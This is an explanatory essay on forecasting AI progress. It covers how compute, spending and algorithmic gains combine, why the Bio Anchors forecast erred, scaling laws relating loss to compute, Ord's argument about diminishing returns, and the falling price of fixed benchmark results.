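Errors arise when a forecaster changes one rate and keeps the other. On a constant budget, compute would grow only 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying that by 3 gives 4.5, but the formula gives 1.49^1.39 × 1.6, or 2.8. The 4.5 is too high because it removes the extra compute from one factor but leaves its effect in the other. The exponent comes from networks far smaller than current ones, so the size of the correction is only illustrative.

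### When the scarcest input sets the pace

By definition, training compute equals spending times operations per dollar. But multiplying compute by an efficiency gain is an assumption, and inputs such as training text and researchers may not multiply this way.

In a product, any input can make up for any other. Ten times the compute is worth as much as ten times the efficiency. Economists call inputs complements when each is of little use without the other. In the extreme case, output depends only on whichever is scarcer:

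output = min(x, y)

If x grows tenfold a year and y doubles, output soon grows no faster than y. Multiplying the two rates would give 20-fold growth.

Language models show a milder version. Their loss is roughly a fixed minimum plus two terms, one for the size of the network and one for the amount of training text. Suppose each term is 0.1 and falls with the 0.37th power of its input. A developer with 100 times the compute can make both the network and the text ten times larger, which cuts the sum of the two terms from 0.2 to 0.085. If no more text is available, all the extra compute has to go into a larger network, and the sum falls only to 0.118. Even an infinitely large network can't bring it below 0.1, which a developer with enough text could reach with about 42 times the original compute. (Training on the same text repeatedly would help somewhat.)

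Even when inputs do multiply, they can count for different amounts. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model AI research as

output = productivity × compute^0.2 × researchers^0.8

The exponents come from the share of income that American research organisations pay to their employees, about 80 per cent, and were not fitted to AI data. If compute doubles every two years and nothing else changes, the formula gives a doubling of output only every ten years, which is about how fast the numbers of AI papers and patents have grown.

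Machine-learning benchmark scores have improved faster, with Douglas and Verstyuk's index of them doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. One likely reason for the gap is that their compute figures assume AI uses a constant share of all American computing. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022, so AI's share has probably grown a lot. Still, the formula shows how misleading it can be to simply multiply the trends when forecasting research output rather than effective compute.

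### The Bio Anchors forecast

The best-known forecast built from the three trends is Bio Anchors, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. When Cotra released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

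Cotra first used comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute such a model would need with 2020 algorithms. Epoch AI summarises these comparisons as follows.

| Comparison | Central estimate, operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-like network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Brain-like network, feedback within about 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
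| Brain-like network, feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| All nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |

"Feedback" here means the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network helped. The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all the estimates are too low. GPT-3 used about 3×10^23 operations.

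Cotra then projected how quickly developers would close the gap. The table compares the rates Cotra assumed for the years after 2025 with those measured by late 2026.

| Trend | Cotra's assumption | Factor a year | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computing | Halves every 2.5 years | 1.32 | 1.49 |
| Spending on the largest run | Doubles every 2 years | 1.41 | 3.5 |
| Compute needed for a fixed result | Halves every 2 to 3 years | 1.26 to 1.41 | about 3 |
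| Product | | 2.4 to 2.6 | 15.6 |

The model also limited each trend. Spending could not exceed 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP, hardware gains would level off after a millionfold improvement, and each biological comparison had its own cap on algorithmic progress. The model gave an 8 per cent chance that the necessary compute would be affordable before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100, with a median of 2052.

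### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He agrees that the hardware needed for human-level AI falls over time while the hardware available rises, so the two must eventually cross. But dating the crossing would require a graph of how human knowledge of computer science grows and another of how much hardware each level of knowledge requires, and neither graph exists. He argues that the brain's use of computation is no better a guide to the date than its use of energy, and nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can run on 20 watts, as the brain does.

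In the essay, written as a dialogue, a character representing Open Philanthropy replies that the model already includes algorithmic progress, with compute requirements halving every two to three years. Yudkowsky answers that if methods had become about 50 times more efficient since before deep learning, the old methods with 50 times the compute should reproduce any result of 2021.

This is a good argument against a constant multiplier. The experiments with LSTMs support it, since the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer grows faster than the transformer's own. But effective compute may still be useful for forecasting over a limited period in which researchers keep improving similar methods.

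### Which assumption failed

By February 2026, the forecast's median in the 2050s seemed much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, published that month, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that the general approach had still worked well. AI had improved mainly through more compute and measurable gains in efficiency, without the kind of new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. Alexander thinks the forecast failed mainly because Cotra estimated algorithmic progress at about 30 per cent a year, while later data put it at 200 per cent.

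Cotra spent less time on this estimate than on any other major part of the model. It came mostly from Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet result, which Cotra gave as a halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years, reasoning that researchers can make faster progress on a narrow benchmark than on something as broad as transformative AI.

Alexander says Cotra was close on hardware and spending, which is true up to 2025. Cotra expected a training run costing $1 billion by then, and Grok 4 cost about $500 million. But Cotra also expected spending growth to slow sharply after 2025, and the trend showed no such slowdown by late 2026.

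A rough calculation shows how much each assumption matters. Alexander describes the gap between 2020 models and human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Dividing twelve by the total growth rate, in orders of magnitude per year, gives the number of years needed to close the gap. This ignores the model's caps and Cotra's faster spending growth before 2025.

| Rates used from 2020 | Effective compute, factor a year | Years needed | Date |
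|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, with algorithms doubling in efficiency every 2.5 years | 2.5 | 31 | 2051 |
| The same, but algorithms at 3 a year | 5.6 | 16 | 2036 |
| The same, but spending at 3.5 a year | 6.1 | 15 | 2035 |
| All three at late-2026 rates | 15.6 | 10 | 2030 |

Correcting the assumption about either algorithms or spending alone moves the date by about 15 years. So Alexander's explanation is right about algorithms but somewhat understates the error in the spending assumption, at least if the recent growth in spending is the correct rate. These dates are not forecasts, because twelve orders of magnitude is itself a guess and companies can't keep raising their spending at this pace for long.

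The retrospective reports a similar result from Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Bio Anchors, a more detailed model that gives about 2030 when measured rates replace the original ones. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that Davidson's model and a later one by Epoch AI kept Cotra's way of estimating the compute requirement but also modeled how AI systems help with AI research.

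The original forecast also looked more certain than it was. Barnett (2022), in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, pointed out that Cotra used a single number for each of the three growth rates. Cotra gave a distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude for the compute requirement, but the final result left out the uncertainty about the rates. Including it would have made both very early and very late dates more likely.

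Barnett expected the correction to mostly push dates later, because he thought a halving of computing prices every 2.5 years was too optimistic. He has been wrong about that so far. But a reader who works in the chip industry raised a problem that still applies to long forecasts. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. If better chips depend on spending a growing share of the economy on factories, holding that share constant would slow progress about sixfold. Another reader replied that newer factories also produce more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. If the first reader is right, forecasts of hardware and spending will tend to be wrong at the same time.

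Other forecasters did worse with the same model. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, about several of the model's inputs. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put their answers into Cotra's model, which moved the median from 2050, Cotra's rounded figure, to about 2090. The superforecasters expected computing prices to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4 years. They expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but this made little difference, probably because the model caps that progress. They estimated that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, a figure that actual costs passed in 2023.

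The starting level may also have been wrong. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays a reader's point that these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Cotra's own rates imply that algorithms improve 100- to 1,000-fold in 20 years, so the estimate can't have depended much on how good the algorithms of 2020 were. Removing the whole 2.5 orders of magnitude would still bring the date forward by only about six years at 2.5-fold growth a year.

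### "The Colliding Exponentials of AI"

*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a simpler forecast by projecting the three trends to 2030 and multiplying them.

| Trend | Forecast growth, 2020–2030 | Factor a year | Later measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 100 to 1,000 | 1.6 to 2.0 | about 3 |
| Budgets | 1,000 to 10,000 | 2.0 to 2.5 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
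| Hardware | 8 to 13 | 1.23 to 1.29 | 1.44 to 1.49 |
| Product | 800,000 to 130 million | 3.9 to 6.5 | 12.5 to 15.6 |

The budget figures don't quite fit together. The post puts GPT-3's training cost at $4.6 million and forecasts runs costing $1 billion to $10 billion by 2030, a 220- to 2,200-fold increase. It also counts Microsoft's DeepSpeed, a library that runs training several times faster on the same chips, as an algorithmic improvement. Running the chips faster doesn't change the number of operations, so that gain belongs under operations per dollar. Including it in both categories would count it twice.

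The range for the product comes from multiplying all the low estimates together and all the high estimates together, which assumes the three errors are perfectly correlated. If the errors were independent, the range would be narrower, from about 2 million to 53 million.

All three estimates were too low, so even the wider range was too narrow. Grok 4 used 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. If algorithms improved 3-fold a year, they would have multiplied that by 243 over the same five years, for a total increase of about 390,000-fold. The post's most optimistic path would have reached only 11,000-fold by then. Even if algorithms improved just 2-fold a year, the total would be 51,000-fold.

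The post, like Cotra, relied on AlexNet to measure algorithmic progress, and readers thought this made its forecast too high. One argued that once researchers know how to solve a task, they can always find ways to do it with less compute, so these gains are weak evidence about progress on harder, unsolved tasks. The post's author then added a note expressing less confidence in algorithmic progress. Alexander concludes from later research that the AlexNet figure was instead too low, because researchers had already made the easy improvements on such a simple task.

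## How compute turns into capability: power laws and diminishing returns

AI models improve much more slowly than the 15.6-fold yearly rise in effective compute, which measures what goes into them. How much more slowly depends on how improvement is measured. Researchers have studied loss, a language model's error in predicting text, more thoroughly than any other measure.

### How loss works

A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Researchers take the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, and average the negative logarithm over a large amount of text:

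loss = average of −log(probability of the actual next token)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. If it always gave the right token a probability of 1/20, its loss would be log 20, or about 3. Perplexity is exp(loss), so in the second case it is 20, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Because loss is a logarithm, a small difference in loss per token becomes a large difference in probability over a long passage. A model whose loss is 0.05 lower than another's gives a typical passage of 100 tokens about 150 times the probability (exp(0.05 × 100) ≈ 148).

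### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell smoothly as a power law in model size, in the amount of text and in compute, as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

loss ∝ parameters^(−0.076)

loss ∝ training tokens^(−0.095)

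loss ∝ compute^(−0.050)

The exponents are elasticities, so an exponent of −0.05 means that 1 per cent more compute lowers loss by 0.05 per cent. Doubling compute lowers loss by 3.4 per cent, and ten times the compute lowers it by 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times the compute, because (2^20)^(−0.05) = 1/2.

The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. Design details mattered little by comparison. Varying a network's proportions 40-fold while keeping its parameter count fixed changed the loss by only a few per cent. This regularity made the result influential because a developer could train small models and predict fairly well how a much larger one would perform.

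Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend had to flatten, since text is never fully predictable. They also found that their equations contradict each other beyond around 9×10^23 operations and a loss of 1.7, where the compute law predicts a lower loss than the law for the amount of training text allows. They thought this point was many orders of magnitude away, although their estimate of its position was uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. Later the same year, GPT-3 was trained with about a third of that compute.

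Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the limit into the equation. They trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

with N for parameters and D for training tokens, as before. The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms make up the reducible loss.

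Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. To get the lowest loss from a given amount of compute C, the fit implies that N should grow as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. Both terms then fall at the same rate, since 0.45 × 0.34 and 0.55 × 0.28 both come to about 0.154:

reducible loss ∝ compute^(−0.154)

Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 90 times more compute, while halving the whole loss under the 2020 law takes a million times more. Most of the difference arises because the first figure covers only the reducible part of the loss. With 5.8×10^23 operations, the 2022 equation gives a loss of about 1.93, of which only 0.24 is reducible, so no amount of additional compute could lower the total by more than about 12 per cent.

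In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised favouring larger models, reasoning that they learn more from each token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this advice looks odd at first, since loss fell faster with more text than with more parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues later gave different advice and attributed much of the difference to the training schedule. The 2020 experiments used one schedule length for all models, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to be.

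### What later work revised

Both sets of numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed that their smallest and largest models implied slightly different slopes. Two of their methods also gave almost fivefold different estimates of the compute a model with 10 trillion parameters should get. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which partly reconstructed their data, disputed their reported confidence intervals. In an analysis of algorithmic progress, Whitfill used a later value of 0.37 for the text exponent instead of 0.28. With that value, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times as much compute instead of 90 times.

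The general power-law form has held up better than the specific numbers fitted to it. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) still fits loss as a constant plus a power of compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model because the slope can change between ranges or set-ups.

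Leading companies rarely published their models' losses until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a series going back to 2022. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports its models' loss on company code they had not seen in training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the series for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

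That is roughly 2 per cent a year before the change and 18 per cent a year after it. Under the 2020 law, a fivefold increase in training compute each year would lower loss by about 8 per cent a year. OpenAI's models improved more slowly than that for three years and then much faster.

The slow period partly reflects OpenAI's shift to improving its models mainly in later stages of training. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. Pachocki attributes the recent speed-up mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and partly to AI helping with the work.

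The bend could also be a measurement problem. OpenAI used a fairly small sample of code, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how it splits text into tokens. But Anthropic's figures, published in December, bend in the same direction. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on them, gives losses of 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023, 0.279 for models from mid-2024 to early 2025, 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. The two companies' losses are in different units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

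Larger training runs can't explain all of Anthropic's improvement. According to its co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, a fifth of what Grok 4 took in 2025. A scaling law fitted to one training recipe can't predict a trend over several years when the recipe is also improving.

### What steady growth in compute does to loss

A scaling law relates loss to compute, whereas a trend in the manner of Moore's Law relates a quantity to time. To get from one to the other, suppose compute grows at a constant continuous rate g. With an exponent of α,

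loss ∝ exp(gt)^(−α) = exp(−αgt)

Loss also changes exponentially, but at α times the rate. In terms of doubling and halving times,

halving time of loss = doubling time of compute / α

Training compute doubles every 0.43 years. With a scaling exponent α of 0.05, loss halves every 0.43 / 0.05 = 8.6 years. The table applies the same calculation to other growth rates and adds the 2022 exponent for reducible loss.

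| What grows | Factor a year | Fall in loss a year, 2020 exponent | Years to halve loss | Years to halve reducible loss, 2022 exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, Moore's Law | 1.41 | 1.7% | 40 | 13 |
| AI hardware per dollar | 1.49 | 2.0% | 35 | 11 |
| Training compute | 5 | 8% | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Effective compute | 15.6 | 13% | 5 | 1.6 |

Because loss follows a power law in compute, exponential growth in compute produces a slower exponential decline in loss. Plotted over time on a logarithmic scale, both trends are straight lines, but the line for loss is one-twentieth as steep as the line for compute. Extrapolating the compute trend can give a reasonable forecast of loss, as long as the exponent holds and the irreducible part of the loss is small or already subtracted.

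If compute grows linearly instead, loss falls by a smaller percentage each year. Suppose a developer starts with one unit of compute and adds one more every year. In the first year compute doubles, and loss falls by 3.4 per cent. In the tenth year compute rises from 10 units to 11, and loss falls by 0.5 per cent. In the hundredth year loss falls by 0.05 per cent, and halving the original loss would take about a million years.

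If a developer adds the same amount of compute every year, progress slows. Compute has to keep multiplying for loss to keep falling at a steady percentage rate, which is one reason the growth in spending matters so much to AI forecasts.

### Why a small exponent looks like a logarithm

People often say that AI improves with the logarithm of compute. This is not quite a power law, but it is hard to tell from one when the exponent is small. Measuring compute C as a multiple of its starting level, the power law is

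C^(−α) = exp(−α log C) ≈ 1 − α log C

The approximation is good while α log C is well below 1. With α at 0.05, it works over a surprisingly large range.

| Increase in compute | Loss remaining, power law | Loss remaining, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 100-fold | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 1 million-fold | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 1 billion-fold | 0.35 | −0.04 |

If compute grows by up to a hundredfold, ordinary scatter in the data could easily hide the difference between a power law and a logarithm, but at a billionfold the logarithm predicts a negative loss, which is impossible.

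Long forecasts depend on whether output grows with the logarithm of compute or with a small positive power of it. If compute grows exponentially, the logarithm gives steady linear gains, while the power law (for 1/loss, say) gives slow exponential gains. Over a few years these look almost the same. Epoch AI finds that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen along a roughly straight line since September 2024, but two years of data on an artificial scale can't show which formula is right.

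### Ord's scaling paradox

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that the scaling laws behind the AI boom show remarkably poor returns. Ord notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each model was clearly better than the last, but in most fields people would expect that from 70 times the resources. If visible progress kept requiring such increases, they would normally conclude that the approach was failing.

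Ord then turns to the 2020 scaling law. The well-known charts show loss falling steadily from one corner to the other, but both axes are logarithmic and the horizontal one covers a far larger range. On the compute chart, loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a million-fold. Defining accuracy as 1/loss makes the cost easier to see:

compute required ∝ accuracy^20

The amount of text required grows as the 11th power of accuracy, and the number of parameters grows as the 13th. Computer scientists generally consider a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a power of the problem's size rather than exponentially, but the powers in practice are rarely above 3.

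Ord's arithmetic is correct, but the 20th power depends on choosing 1/loss as the measure of accuracy. A fall in loss from 6 to 3 doubles 1/loss but lowers perplexity from 403 to 20, a 20-fold improvement. If the goal is to approach the best possible prediction rather than a loss of zero, the 2022 law gives roughly the 6.5th power.

Ord thinks the 2022 results make matters worse. Their curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line, so the compute needed for a given accuracy grows faster than any fixed power. An irreducible loss produces this kind of bend, because a model can't be more certain than the text allows. The bend is a problem if the goal is zero loss, but it doesn't show that the remaining improvements are less useful.

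### Loss is not capability

The usual reply to Ord is that people don't buy models for their loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a related point about OpenAI's proposal to use loss as a basis for limits on AI development. He explains that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for results such as a correct solution or working code.

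The figures below show how much can change without any improvement in loss. 凤凰网 reports them from Kaplan's article. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
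| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. So a forecast based only on pretraining loss would have missed much of the progress between 2024 and 2025.

This is strong evidence that capability doesn't always track loss. It is weaker evidence against diminishing returns, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning also use compute. In *The Scaling Series*, a collection of essays that includes *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord argues that reinforcement learning uses compute even less efficiently than pretraining does. A model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before getting feedback on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times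 less information per hour of reinforcement learning than per hour of pretraining.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile at first because companies had used so little of it that they could increase it 10- or 100-fold before doubling the total compute used for training. Ord doubts that they can repeat such a gain for so little extra compute. In replies to readers in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he expects companies to settle on a mixture of more pretraining, more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer once all three have become similarly expensive to expand.

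### Large gains from small falls in loss

Even where loss does track capability, a small change in loss may mean a large change in capability. Hoffmann and colleagues compared two DeepMind models trained with about the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these sizes, the 2022 equation gives losses of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of less than 3 per cent. But Chinchilla answered 67.5 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher.

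OpenAI's series covers a larger range. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI reports that models with a loss below 0.8 developed transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. The loss fell by less than a quarter from GPT-3.5 to the latest of these models.

One possible explanation is that some of the loss is irreducible, though how much is unknown. Total loss fell by 16 per cent, from 0.91 to 0.76. If the irreducible part were 0.6, the reducible part would have fallen by nearly half, from 0.31 to 0.16. Pachocki expects that as models approach this limit, smaller and smaller falls in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability.

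Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps. A model that makes an error in 1 per cent of steps completes 100 steps without an error 37 per cent of the time. Halving the error rate raises this to 61 per cent. Ord found that a constant failure rate for each minute a task would take a human explains how AI agents' success falls on longer tasks in METR's tests. If the rate is constant, halving it doubles the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. But nobody has shown that a given fall in loss reduces failures by a fixed amount.

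The evidence that AI models have made large gains is much stronger than the evidence for a stable relationship between loss and capability. As thezvi points out, loss and mathematical ability could improve together without one causing the other, since most things about AI models improve over time. And after OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster in 2026, the rise in its models' scores on the Epoch index did not accelerate as much, according to the METR analysis cited by 凤凰网. A forecast of those scores based on the earlier relationship between loss and scores would have been too high.

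### Charts with compute on a logarithmic axis

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. One plotted accuracy against training compute and the other against inference compute. In both, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

Ord warns that people easily misread such charts. A straight line means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor, although it looks like steady progress. Suppose a model scores 20 per cent at $1 a problem and gains 20 percentage points whenever spending rises tenfold. Going from 20 to 40 per cent costs an extra $9 a problem, from 40 to 60 another $90, and from 60 to 80 another $900. Spending that grows exponentially for linear gains is typical of brute-force methods, which try one possibility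 after another.

These charts can also make a new model look better than it is. If a newer model scores higher but also uses ten times the compute, it may just be further along the same line. To show that the model itself improved, a company has to compare it with the old one at equal compute or show that it reaches the same score with less compute. Ord found little evidence of such an improvement between o1 and its successor o3.

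High inference costs are also harder to absorb than high training costs, because they can't be spread over more customers. Ord compared a reasoning model with the model it was built from and found that most of the improvement came from reasoning about 30 times as long, and less from better answers at the same length.

The best-supported reply to Ord is that the price of a given result falls quickly, by 13-fold a year on Epoch AI's estimate for fixed test scores. At that rate, an answer that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and $6 in two. Ord grants that better algorithms lower costs, but he compares this to changing the constant in front of an exponential formula, which leaves the cost rising just as steeply from one level to the next.

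That is largely right at any given moment, although the transformer also changed the slope. But over time the constant matters a great deal. In the example with 20 points per tenfold increase, a tenfold yearly fall in cost would add 20 points a year for a buyer whose spending stayed the same. The next 20 points would still cost ten times as much as the last 20. The gains would have to end by the time the score reached 100 per cent.

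Falling prices help those who wait more than those who go first, because the first developer to achieve a result has to pay the original price. Ord's argument therefore applies mostly to the frontier.

### Whether value grows faster than cost

Ord doesn't conclude that AI companies are irrational. In 2020 the largest training runs were still small compared with what a big company could afford, so companies could increase compute thousands of times, even with poor returns. The reward might also be enormous if AI could eventually do much of the world's work. And if each generation of models earns enough to pay for the next, companies can continue until they run short of something other than money, such as electricity, chips or training data. Financial returns could then grow quickly despite slow technical gains.

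Sam Altman generalizes this in *Three Observations*, writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, counting training compute, data and inference compute. This is close to Ord's premise, but Altman adds that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

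The two relations can be combined in the same way as growth and scaling laws. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources R, and value grows exponentially with intelligence at some rate c, then

value = exp(c × log R) = R^c

With c at 0.5, ten times the resources would create only about three times the value, so returns would diminish. With c at 1, value would grow in proportion to resources. With c at 1.5, the same tenfold increase in resources would multiply value by about 32. Super-exponential growth means that c itself rises with intelligence, so value must eventually exceed cost, but an investor can't tell from this when that will happen. Altman's conclusion about investment depends on c, but he gives no data from which to estimate it.

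Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* makes the good point that "linearly increasing intelligence" only means something if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence, and nobody has established such a scale. Stretching the scale would change both of Altman's relations, the one between resources and intelligence and the one between intelligence and value. It would not change the combined relation between resources and value, which is the one investors can check against costs and revenues.

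Thresholds are the most plausible reason value might grow so fast. A proof that might have settled a decades-old question may be worth nothing if one step is wrong. OpenAI had given its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which then began to produce one groundbreaking result after another. A gradual improvement in the model led to a sudden change in its usefulness, at least in mathematics.

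But Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at those levels of loss, and he doesn't know which ones will appear at 0.70. Kaplan and colleagues had raised the same possibility in 2020, comparing loss to economic growth, which gives no indication of the particular inventions behind it. Thresholds may therefore be a reason to expect some large jumps in value, but they don't provide a rate to use in a forecast.

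A commenter in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* asked Ord for evidence of how a model's value changes with its abilities. The commenter considered valuing a model's work at the hourly wage of a person doing the same job. If a model could do a job that takes a person twice as long, its work would then be worth twice as much, so it would be worse value for money if its cost more than doubled. The commenter thought this calculation was too simple.

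Evidence about cost is also limited. Ord calculates that between GPT-2 and recent agents, parameter counts grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens generated per task about 100,000-fold. Together, these would raise the computation per task 400 million-fold, before accounting for large gains in efficiency. He suspects that the cost of the longest tasks is rising faster than their length, but says the trend he extracted from METR's data is noisy and the evidence is weak.

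## Three measures of AI's output and the different curves they give

People who use AI care less about its loss than about what it costs, how well it handles hard problems and how much work they can give it. Researchers track these with the price of reaching a fixed test score, an index that combines many tests, and the length of task a model can complete. In recent years the price has fallen exponentially, the index has risen linearly and the task length has grown exponentially.

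### The price of a fixed result

Under Moore's Law, a fixed amount of computing became cheaper every year. The closest counterpart in AI is the price of a fixed result. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman with Luke Emberson, Epoch AI, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over about three years. The price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter. After a year, that leaves 8 per cent (0.53^4) of the original price, a 13-fold fall.

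Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a model in OpenAI's o3 series that, at the end of January 2025, could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. That is a fall of nearly 100-fold a year, far faster than the average.

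| What Epoch AI measured | Fall per quarter | Factor a year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 13 | 3.2 months |
| Mathematics problems | 50–52% | 16–19 | 2.8–3.0 months |
| Game puzzles | 39–43% | 7–10 | 3.6–4.3 months |
| A score that a model has just reached | 66% | 75 | 1.9 months |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7 | 5.4 months |

The price of any one capability therefore drops steeply at first and then flattens on a logarithmic chart, whereas Moore's Law follows a straight line. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can briefly charge a premium, which competitors soon remove. The 13-fold rate is an average over new and old capabilities, so it is a poor guide to either. For a two-year-old capability, it would imply a price in a year of 1/13 of today's, but the measured rate suggests a little over 1/5.

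Roodman and Bye also write that AI has become cheaper "six times faster than compute". The comparison is between logarithmic rates. The natural logarithm of 13, AI's factor for one year, is 2.56. A sixth of that is 0.43, so compute became cheaper by a factor of 1.53 a year and took six years to get as much cheaper as AI did in one (1.53^6 is about 13). By the same calculation, the price of DNA sequencing fell by a factor of 1.9 a year, that of lithium batteries by 1.15, and that of electricity by 1.05 in the century up to 1973.

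The series for computing stops in 2001, but using the recent rate for AI chips, a factor of 1.49 a year, would hardly change the comparison, since AI's price would then have fallen 6.4 times as fast. A bigger weakness is that the comparison sets about three years of AI prices against six decades of computing. Tom's Hardware notes that the AI prices from before 2023 are extrapolated from the later trend and outside research.

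### Algorithms, hardware and competition

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a slower fall and split it into causes. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, and fitted

log(price) = a + b × log(score / (1 − score)) + c × time

The last coefficient, c, gives the change in price over time for models with the same score. The main sample includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Among these, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, considerably faster than among all models.

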